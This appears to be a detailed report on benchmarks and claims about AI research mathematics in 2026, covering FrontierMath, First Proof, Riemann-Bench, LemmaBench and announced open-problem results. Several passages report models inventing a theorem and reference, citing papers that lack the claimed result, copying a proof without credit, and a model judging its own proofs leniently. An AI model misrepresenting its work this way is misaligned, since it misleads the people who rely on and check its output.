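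| Sep 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 100% | v2 | Epoch AI, via LLM Reference |
| Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 78% | v2 | Epoch AI, via LLM Reference |

Test conditions also varied. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI's staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website because the automated connection kept timing out. Three Tier 4 problems counted as wrong for Gemini 3 Pro because connection errors stopped it from finishing them. The v2 figures from LLM Reference show each model at its best setting, which makes every score slightly higher.

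OpenAI's early tests of its o3 model produced different scores from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested several possible reasons, including that OpenAI may have used more computation or a smaller, 180-problem version of the benchmark. A gap of a few points between two rows therefore means little, especially on Tier 4, where one problem is worth two points. But such differences in procedure could not plausibly explain the difference between 6% and 98%.

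### The June 2026 correction

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch released version 2 of the benchmark on 12 June, having corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems had errors.

Errors of this kind usually lower scores, as the wrong answer to GSM8K's soda problem does. In January 2026 Epoch AI had already found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved one Tier 4 problem but had not received credit because of a marking error. In one of the public samples, the mistake was in the question, and several models had correctly answered the problem as printed.

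Epoch AI reported that all models scored higher on v2, while their ranking stayed similar. For example, the same model, GPT-5 Pro, solved 13% of the old Tier 4 (6 of 48 problems) and 19.5% of the new one (8 of 41). With such small numbers of problems, luck could account for some of the increase.

The jump from 38% in March to 88% in June therefore reflects both better models and corrected problems, but the corrections can explain only part of it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in v1. Of those 48, 41 remained in v2, and at most 12 of the 41 had changed. If all 18 problems it solved were kept, and it would also have solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%. Claude Fable 5 solved 36, or 88%. So at least 15 percentage points of the rise came from something other than the corrections, most likely a better model, though luck between runs could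 change that figure slightly.

A cleaner comparison uses v2 scores alone. On the same 41 problems GPT-5 Pro, a model from October 2025, solved 8. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra solved 40 by September. This is the best evidence that FrontierMath offers about speed, and it shows an extremely fast rise in eleven months. It can't show whether the pace changed along the way, because Fable 5 had left only five problems for any later model to gain. (How much ability each extra problem represents is a separate question.)

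The errors probably also explain why some problems seemed out of reach. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that even repeated runs of every available model would leave more than 30% of the benchmark unsolved. By March 2026, models had solved only 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems across all runs.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

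OpenAI paid for FrontierMath while its own models were competing for the top score. It commissioned and owns the original 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Under their agreement, Epoch AI couldn't name OpenAI as the funder without its permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before announcing o3's FrontierMath score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted mistakes and said the institute should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

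By March 2026 OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, with solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the solutions for the other 20. Withholding only the solutions is less secure, because a company that has a question can work out its own solution. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, complained that OpenAI would own and see even the questions in a planned set of 50 held-out problems. A company could also gain an advantage without training on the problems, for instance by testing several versions of a model on them and releasing the one that did best.

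On Tier 4, OpenAI's models did worse on the problems OpenAI had than on the held-out ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they had benefited from this access.

| Model | Held-out problems solved (of 20) | Problems OpenAI had, solved (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 5 (25%) | 3 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 10 (50%) | 5 (18%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 11 (55%) | 7 (25%) |

These samples are too small to prove much. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 of 20 problems in one group (55%) and 7 of 28 in the other (25%), a gap that Epoch AI found was not statistically significant. If the two groups were equally hard for the model, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The results are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 34% to 74% in the first group and 13% to 43% in the second.

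The table's three results aren't independent tests either, because all three models were given the same problems. They may have done better on the held-out problems just because those were easier or contained fewer errors, in which case the comparison could hide a real advantage. For example, a model that would have scored 15% on the 28 harder problems without help might have scored 25% with it, still far below its 55% on the easier ones.

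In Tiers 1 to 3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of them and 42% of the held-out problems. This difference wasn't significant either, but the held-out group had only 53 problems. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points against them, so the result is consistent with either no advantage or a substantial one for the problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

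Scores from OpenAI's rivals are better evidence about Tier 4 than OpenAI's own, because OpenAI's access to the benchmark is exclusive. Epoch AI gave Anthropic neither the problems nor the solutions, yet Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, above the 83% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 95% in September. Tier 4 is therefore close to saturation even without OpenAI's scores.

Testing any company's model through that company's own service could leak the questions, because the company receives them, though not the answers. Epoch AI ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's computers for data security, but it can't do this with models that only their developers can run.

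### After saturation

By the autumn of 2026 the strongest models could solve nearly every Tier 4 problem, although Google's Gemini 4 Argon missed about a fifth of them. The problems are unpublished and come from many branches of mathematics, so memory or a narrow trick is unlikely to explain most of the scores. Difficulty for humans was again a poor guide to difficulty for AI, since Claude Fable 5 did as well on Tier 4 as on Tiers 1 to 3, which include undergraduate problems.

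FrontierMath barely tests proof-writing. One model's solution to a Tier 4 problem by the number theorist Ken Ono earned its point even though Ono, whose review was generally favourable, found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour, according to Epoch AI.

Final-answer problems also help the solver in ways that research doesn't. Because the degree-19 problem has a single correct answer, any polynomial that meets the conditions must produce it, so a solver who finds one can stop looking. The setter also knows that the problem can be solved, and no one has that assurance about an open problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems with a budget of $300 for each, and the model solved 3% of them.

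FrontierMath supplies the problems, so its scores are not evidence about whether a model could have written them. Deciding which calculations are worth doing and turning them into problems with checkable answers is often a large part of the research.

According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Epoch's Greg Burnham argued in May 2026 that new benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only problems, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who do better than AI. FrontierMath had all four when it began. Benchmarks made of open problems give up the experts' advantage, because experts haven't solved those problems either. Benchmarks that require research-level proofs in ordinary mathematical prose give up easy grading.

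## How well does AI write research-level proofs that experts can grade?

The answer to a research question can be easy to guess but extremely hard to prove. Suppose someone splits a $1 prize into shares, and you win each share independently with probability p. Your average winnings are p dollars. For which values of p is your chance of winning at least that average always p or more, whatever the sizes of the shares?

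With three equal shares and p = 0.4, at least two shares must win to reach 40 cents. The chance of that is 35.2%, below the required 40%. Three equal shares are a counterexample for every p between 1/3 and 1/2, and two equal shares are a counterexample for every p between 1/2 and 1. The natural guess is that the condition holds for every p up to 1/3. If that is right, a program that marks only final answers would give the guess full credit. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov contributed this problem to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They had proved the condition only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspected that proving it up to 1/3 might be as hard as settling a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

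Peer review of a typical research-level proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Even when experts agree on what is wrong with a proof, they can disagree about whether the flaw is minor or fatal.

### First Proof's trial round

First Proof began in February 2026 as an informal experiment by eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medalist Martin Hairer. They wanted a test without any involvement from AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford had turned down a paid invitation to write test problems because he thought there should be "a broader, independent and public effort".

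*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from the team's own research. The team had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never posted the answers online. Most of the questions were lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem, and many were too minor to publish alone. Anyone could attempt them with any AI system in the roughly one week before the team released its own proofs on 13 February.

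The team had first given public models one attempt at each question. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten questions, but only two held up when experts read them, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

OpenAI entered a model that it was still training and claimed much more. The Sociable quotes the company as counting five proofs with a high chance of being correct, and also quotes a count of six, which includes the attempt at question 2. Outside mathematicians found possible holes in at least one of the six. Another group claimed solutions to questions 3 and 10, but both were still "under audit" when Armstrong, Kempe and Munos described the attempt in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*.

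It is unclear how much of this work the AI systems did alone. First Proof's rules excluded mathematical ideas from people, but nobody enforced them. The Sociable reported that OpenAI's models worked alongside mathematicians with expertise in the relevant fields. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". Scientific American reported that several other entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and models. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked how to judge how much of the work in such cases is human and how much is AI.

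There was no official grading. Mathematicians discussed the entries on a message board, and the organisers found some of the proofs nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. The gap between OpenAI's five or six claims and the public models' two may reflect a stronger model, but it may also reflect expert help, a week of repeated attempts and more lenient checking.

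### Two graded rounds

In the second round, held in May and June, First Proof ran every test itself. Each system received ten new problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them, with no human input. Systems had to use publicly available models, and First Proof published the logs. Only OpenAI and three academic groups accepted these terms. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the academics entered harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and have them check and revise their work.

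Thirty experts graded the 39 proofs without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each proof. They could rate a proof essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected, and the first two ratings counted as a pass. In borderline cases, the organisers told referees to call a gap minor only if they were confident that a competent mathematician could fill it without anyone needing to check the repair. Even with this rule, Scientific American gave the scores as ranges, with four to five problems for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and six to seven for ProofCouncil, a harness built around the same model by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University.

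For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer that passed. The organisers had tried the problems on several slightly weaker models beforehand, and none of those had solved any. One system solved a problem on random processes in a new way that impressed the referees. The three mathematicians who contributed that problem had needed four to five weeks to solve it. No system made real progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks, working on it for a third of his time.

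Another success relied heavily on published work. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently settled an old question about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and joining its ends. He proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he changed the setting so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work on it for years. Three AI systems solved it, all by translating his old proof. Several of their solutions reused his phrasing and even his labels without citing him, which Abouzaid and colleagues said they would have flagged as plagiarism in a human submission.

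The referees also saw many proofs that covered the routine steps in detail and rushed the hardest one, sometimes by calling it standard or by citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. This makes grading slow, because a proof can be correct for pages and then fail at a step that only a specialist would question. Abouzaid told the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

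A third round in October again had about thirty expert graders. First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems and ProofCouncil solved nine, each two more than the companies' and academics' entries, respectively, had solved in June.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
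| Grading | Informal discussion | Two or three experts per proof | Two or three experts per proof |
| OpenAI's entry | 5 or 6 of 10, its own claim | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil | – | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Problems solved by at least one system | No official count | 7 | 10 |

The June and October rounds are the closest thing to a repeated measurement of research-level proof-writing, but a gain of two problems out of ten is weak evidence of improvement. Even if a system's chance of solving each problem stayed the same, it would score at least two higher in October about 20–25% of the time by luck. The two gains also aren't independent, because ProofCouncil runs largely on OpenAI's models. But the October round allowed problems with longer proofs, so its problems may have been harder, and if they were, the scores understate the progress. The fall in cost is clearer. Running OpenAI's entry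 cost $117 in June and $36 in October, while ProofCouncil's cost fell from $3,200 to $1,888.

Other October results show how much a model's results depend on the software around it. A harness called MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra and a second OpenAI model, solved four problems, while Astra alone solved seven. Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, solved three, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), but Siege submitted answers to only five. First Proof had begun to give negative marks for wrong proofs, so withholding a doubtful answer could help a system's score. The fifth system used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, and all its proofs had major errors.

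Correct proofs were still often badly written. The referees found adequate citations in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average marks for exposition.

### Why Riemann-Bench scores were so low

While First Proof was preparing its second round, another test seemed to show that AI could do almost no research mathematics. *RIEMANN-BENCH* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) came from Surge AI, which had helped to create GSM8K. It has 25 private problems that professors, graduate students and former Olympiad medalists with PhDs drew from their own research. Two other experts had to solve each problem from scratch before it was included. Seven leading models tried every problem 100 times, with access to code and web search. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average success rate of 6%.

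FrontierMath scores were already far higher. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, because Surge AI's results don't include GPT-5.4 Pro, which set a FrontierMath record in March. But Gemini 3 Pro was tested on both benchmarks, and it scored 38% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, 19% on Tier 4 and 4% on Riemann-Bench.

Riemann-Bench is labelled research-level, but like FrontierMath it has a program check final answers instead of grading proofs, so the format can't explain its scores. The most likely reason is the choice of problems. Surge AI revised or dropped problems that were not difficult enough, and an expert estimated that the sample problem in the paper would take 40 to 50 hours. "Research-level" describes where a problem comes from, and problems from research range from routine lemmas to questions that take years. With only 25 problems, each is also worth four points,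 so a slightly different selection could have doubled or halved the best score.

AI systems gave passing answers to seven of First Proof's ten research problems in June, so Garre and colleagues were too broad in concluding that research-level mathematics "remains substantially beyond current capabilities". The 6% figure also doesn't cover Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which came later and did far better than earlier models on FrontierMath.

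Some of the failures involved invented mathematics. When asked to count certain algebraic objects, one model made up a theorem, credited it to a nonexistent reference and used it to get 2²⁹⁹, which was far from the correct answer. The program would have accepted the number if it had been right.

### When AI models mark the proofs

Thirty experts can grade a few dozen proofs in a few days, but a benchmark with hundreds of proofs needs a grading method that takes less expert time. IMProofBench, a private set of research-level proof problems from the group behind ProofCouncil, partly addresses this with subquestions that a program can mark. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues note that experts still have to check the proofs.

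*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) uses language models to grade the proofs. Its software collects lemmas from newly posted research papers, so it can produce new problems every week. It also adds the definitions that each lemma relies on. For example, one paper contains the lemma "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even", which can't be understood without its definitions. These are that F(x) = F(1/x) for every positive x, that G(t) = F(eᵗ) and that H(t) = G(t) + 1. Some lemmas from research papers are easy to prove, and with the definitions supplied this one takes a single line: G(−t) = F(1/eᵗ) = F(eᵗ) = G(t), and adding 1 to an even function leaves it even.

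The best score rose from 12.3% on lemmas from August 2025 to 29.6% on those from February 2026 and 40.8% on those from April. But these scores depend heavily on the judge. For the April lemmas, three models each wrote proofs and then judged all three sets. The table gives the share of proofs that each judge accepted.

| Proofs written by | GPT-5.5 as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Gemini 3.1 as judge |
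|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 51.7% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 30.8% | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3% | 40.9% | 51.8% |

As a judge, Gemini 3.1 accepted more than twice as many of its own proofs as GPT-5.5 did. The choice of judge also changed which model came first, since Gemini ranked itself first and the other two judges ranked GPT-5.5 first. Peyronnet and colleagues sensibly used the strictest judge for their headline figure, though a stricter judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

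To measure the AI judges' accuracy, the researchers had mathematicians read 44 proofs from the first batch. Depending on the model, the experts agreed with 67% to 83% of the judges' acceptances, so between a sixth and a third of the accepted proofs were wrong. The sample was small, with 10 to 20 proofs per model, and the researchers had not repeated the check for the later batches. The agreement figure covers only accepted proofs, so it doesn't measure how many correct proofs the judges rejected.

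AI judges sometimes reject good proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a model compared AI proofs of Euclid's propositions with a standard human version. Two propositions concern only square numbers, but the human text also covers cubes. The model marked the AI proofs as incomplete for leaving out the cubes, and two experts overruled it. A judge that relies on a reference solution can easily make this mistake when a proof takes a different route, as several of the best proofs in First Proof did.

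Peyronnet and colleagues' own results suggest that much of the rise from 12% to 41%, which they read as very fast progress, came from changes in the test. GPT-5 wrote and judged the best-scoring proofs in both of the first two batches, so the score rose from 12.3% to 29.6% without a change of model, unless OpenAI had updated GPT-5 in between. DeepSeek-R1, judging its own proofs, scored 11.9% on the August lemmas and 40.9% on the April ones. The later lemmas were probably easier or more clearly stated, partly because the researchers had improved their filters. When GPT-5.5 judged both models' proofs of the April lemmas, its own scored only 13.5 points higher than those of the much older DeepSeek-R1.

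## How often does AI solve open problems?

In trials that count every failure, the most successful AI systems have solved about 3% of the open problems they attempted. In its largest evaluation, OpenAI claims full solutions to about 6% of the problems, or 9% including partial solutions. The most famous results come from announcements that leave out the failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

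In a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao described other weaknesses besides unreported failures, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Companies often don't say how many attempts they made, how much computation they used or how far mathematicians guided the system. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already published. Adamczewski and Bloom add that announcements don't compare different models on the same problems. A new result could therefore mean that models have improved, or only that someone asked a model to solve the problem for the first time.

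### The announced results

Paul Erdős posed some of the first open problems that AI solved. A website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists 1,217 of his problems, of which 652 were still unsolved at the start of September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The problems vary greatly in difficulty and importance. Many that AI solved were obscure and had been forgotten by mathematicians until the website popularised them, and their solutions needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Others, such as the unit-distance conjecture, had been the subject of many papers.

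| Date | Problem | Standing beforehand | System | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | Various Erdős problems | Many obscure, a few famous | Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 5.6 Pro | Some solved in full, others in part |
| 20 May 2026 | Unit-distance conjecture | Open since 1946 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Disproved; outside mathematicians checked the proof, and a Lean version followed |
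| 19 July 2026 | Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Famous conjecture in algebra | Claude Fable 5 | Disproved by an explicit counterexample |
| 1 August 2026 | Ten problems in mathematics and computer science | No progress on the main result for at least a decade, by OpenAI's account | Internal version of GPT-6 Astra | Lean proofs published; peer review had not begun in August |
| 8 September 2026 | One case of the Navier–Stokes problem | Millennium Prize problem | Unreleased OpenAI model | Lean proof differs from the written one; credit disputed |
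| 6 October 2026 | 372 results in many fields | Varied | The same unreleased model | 42% with Lean proofs; three manuscripts withdrawn |
| 26 October 2026 | Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | Known in up to three dimensions | OpenAI model | Proof published for experts to study |
| 26 October 2026 | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Widely assumed to be true | OpenAI model | Disproof and Lean version published; three specialists are checking it |
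| 26 October 2026 | Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Part of a Millennium Prize problem | OpenAI model | Proof withheld |

OpenAI presented the August results as a selection. Its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many. Willison (2026) noticed the omission on the day of the announcement. Ten solutions would mean a success rate of 50% if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, but 1% if it had tried 1,000.

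After the announcement, Zvi wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody knew how much better Astra was than the older models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at solving open problems. To find out, someone would have to give the older models the same ten problems and the same amount of computation.

A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the paper it came with, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas. OpenAI denies this,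 according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The three results of 26 October came with different amounts of evidence. Two of the three specialists checking the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until others can read the proof, the claim adds almost nothing to the evidence about what AI can do.

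### What two of the results show

The unit-distance conjecture was Erdős's proposed limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one centimetre apart. In a large square grid with one-centimetre spacing, most points have four neighbours at that distance. Each pair contains two points, so the grid has about 2n pairs.

A finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of a centimetre, two points are one centimetre apart when they are five steps apart in a straight line or, because 3² + 4² = 5², three steps apart in one direction and four in the other. Most points in a large grid then have twelve partners, which makes about 6n pairs. Still finer grids, with the right spacing, can raise the 6 as high as you like, but this multiple grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

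OpenAI's model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains. If δ were 0.01, for example, the multiple of n would be n^0.01. This is only 10 when n is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, but it would keep growing and eventually far exceed the multiple for square grids.

The model built a grid in a higher-dimensional space and flattened it onto the plane, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians OpenAI asked to check the proof, has improved on the construction, but the best possible arrangement is still unknown.

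Suppose a coloured string connects each pair of guests at a party. One of the August results answers the question of how many guests there can be before some three must all be connected by strings of the same colour.

With two colours, five guests can avoid such a triangle if they sit around a table with red strings between neighbours and blue strings between all other pairs. Six guests can't avoid one, and with three colours the smallest number that can't is 17. Each extra colour at least doubles the largest number of guests who can avoid a triangle, because you can take two copies of a party without one and use the new colour for every string between the copies. This maximum therefore grows at least exponentially with the number of colours.

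Erdős asked whether it grows any faster than that. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its model proved that it does. Whatever fixed factor you choose, even 1,000, the number of guests eventually exceeds what you would get by multiplying by that factor for each colour.

Specialists cared about both questions before any AI attempted them. Other mathematicians quickly used the unit-distance result, for example in a paper showing that a related conjecture about sums and products is false for real numbers.

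### The October release

OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts is easier to assess because the company said it had posed about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report the shares used to calculate the table.

| | Approximate number | Share of the 4,000 problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solutions claimed | 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | 100 | 2.5% |
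| Results with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

The last row overlaps with the two above it. The remaining 38 or so results are neither full solutions nor special cases.

The true success rate could be higher or lower than these figures. The manuscripts contain only the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems too. But some of the claimed solutions may be wrong. The comparison is also inexact because OpenAI counts "result families", each a group of related papers, against individual problems.

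It is also uncertain where the problems came from. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. According to Infobae, they suspected that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, some of the problems were ones that no mathematician had tried to solve. Such problems would still count as open, but they would be easier on average than those people have worked on for decades.

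OpenAI's earlier rate of 45% is also a poor baseline because the pool of problems is uncertain, especially as Leech and colleagues don't describe the problems behind that rate. Suppose a company first poses 220 promising problems and its model solves 100 of them, a rate of 45%. The company then adds 3,780 less promising problems, and the model solves 272. The combined rate is 9%, even though the model is as good as before.

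The rate also seems higher on famous problems than on the pool as a whole. The apparent proofs include 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list ranked by AI, or 18%, and the share would be higher if OpenAI didn't give its model all 500. This is surprising if famous problems are harder. One possible explanation is that they have attracted more published work, which gives a model more techniques to combine. Another is that an AI's ranking of importance is a poor guide to difficulty.

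#### Errors in the manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level.

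Together these make up 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but that counts only those in which people had found errors after four days, and the true share could be much larger. One of the papers is 199 pages long. Infobae's late November account still used the October withdrawal figures, so the lack of a higher number since then is weak evidence that the rest are correct.

Poor writing slows the search for errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, recounts in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* that a senior colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it incomprehensible. Not every paper was this bad, and Hector Pasten in Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other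 mathematicians better than he had come to expect.

The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some serious errors. He is most worried about the results without a Lean proof, which number about 216, or 58% of the total. If a tenth of these turned out to be unfixable, the release would lose around 22 results, and the model's estimated success rate would fall only from 9.3% to 8.8%. The errors would still matter a great deal to anyone who relied on the affected papers.

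The results are not all independent, however, because some of the papers rely on others. One of the most important claims concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem: whether an algorithm can decide, for any equation like y² = x³ − 2, if it has a solution in whole numbers or fractions. (This one does, because x = 3 and y = 5 work.) The model's 62-page proof, if correct, shows that no such algorithm exists. But it depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. If either is wrong, the proof fails too.

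#### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That average covers only the successes, so it excludes the computation spent on roughly 3,600 problems without a published result. It also hides some variation; for instance, OpenAI says its result on the Riemann zeta function didn't come from the standard procedure.

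Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but Sutherland says people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the 3,600 problems that its model failed to solve, which would be more useful than the number alone. Mathematicians could judge how hard the full set of problems was and whether the failures cluster in particular fields. Anyone could also test newer models on the same problems, so the list of failures would be a far better starting point for measuring progress than the 372 successes.

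### Trials with a fixed list of problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős comes closest to a controlled experiment on open problems. Bloom chose 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a human's solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

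GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. With so few successes, the rates are very uncertain. Astra's 2.9% is compatible with an underlying success rate of about 0.4% to 10%. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally likely to solve a problem and had two successes between them, Astra would have solved both about a quarter of the time.

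Epoch AI ran Astra again on the same problems, with larger budgets and other variations. These repeated attempts are much stronger evidence that Astra was better.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
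| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models each tried both problems once, and all eight attempts failed. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

Astra solved two problems on the list every time and three some of the time. Epoch AI made another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems, and none succeeded, so most of the others seem to have been beyond Astra at these budgets. The 3% success rate therefore isn't Astra's chance of solving any given problem on the list.

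Problem 1 is the oldest of the five. Erdős dated it to 1931, when he was 18. Any two different selections from the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 have different sums. The more obvious choice of 1, 2, 4 and 8 also has this property, but its largest number is 8 instead of 7. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers with this property, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like if n is large enough. This was probably the longest-standing open Erdős problem, but it didn't count towards Astra's score because the solution from the benchmark run cost $405.

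The 3% figure probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because the budget has to cover writing the proof in Lean as well as finding it. OpenAI's written disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages long, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 problems and run out of money while translating it into Lean.

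The score is also low partly because the list included only problems that were still unsolved when it was drawn up, which left out those AI had already solved. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August. If we include those, AI solved between 5 of 71 and 7 of 73, or roughly 7–10%. This isn't a fair estimate of any one model's success rate, because the earlier solutions came from companies with no $300 limit.

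#### Problems that a program can check

Two other benchmarks avoid formal proofs by choosing problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduced HorizonMath, which has 113 problems. Many require an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal. Euler solved a famous problem of this type when he showed that the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which comes to 1.644934…, is exactly π²/6. A program compares the model's formula with the known decimal to as many as 20 digits. Other problems require an object that beats the best published example, or one that nobody has yet found.

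Most of the leading models scored below 10%. The set includes some problems that people have already solved, for calibration, so these scores aren't success rates on open problems. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each found three solutions that Wang and colleagues consider new. That is less than 3% of the full set, and would be a slightly higher share of the unsolved problems.

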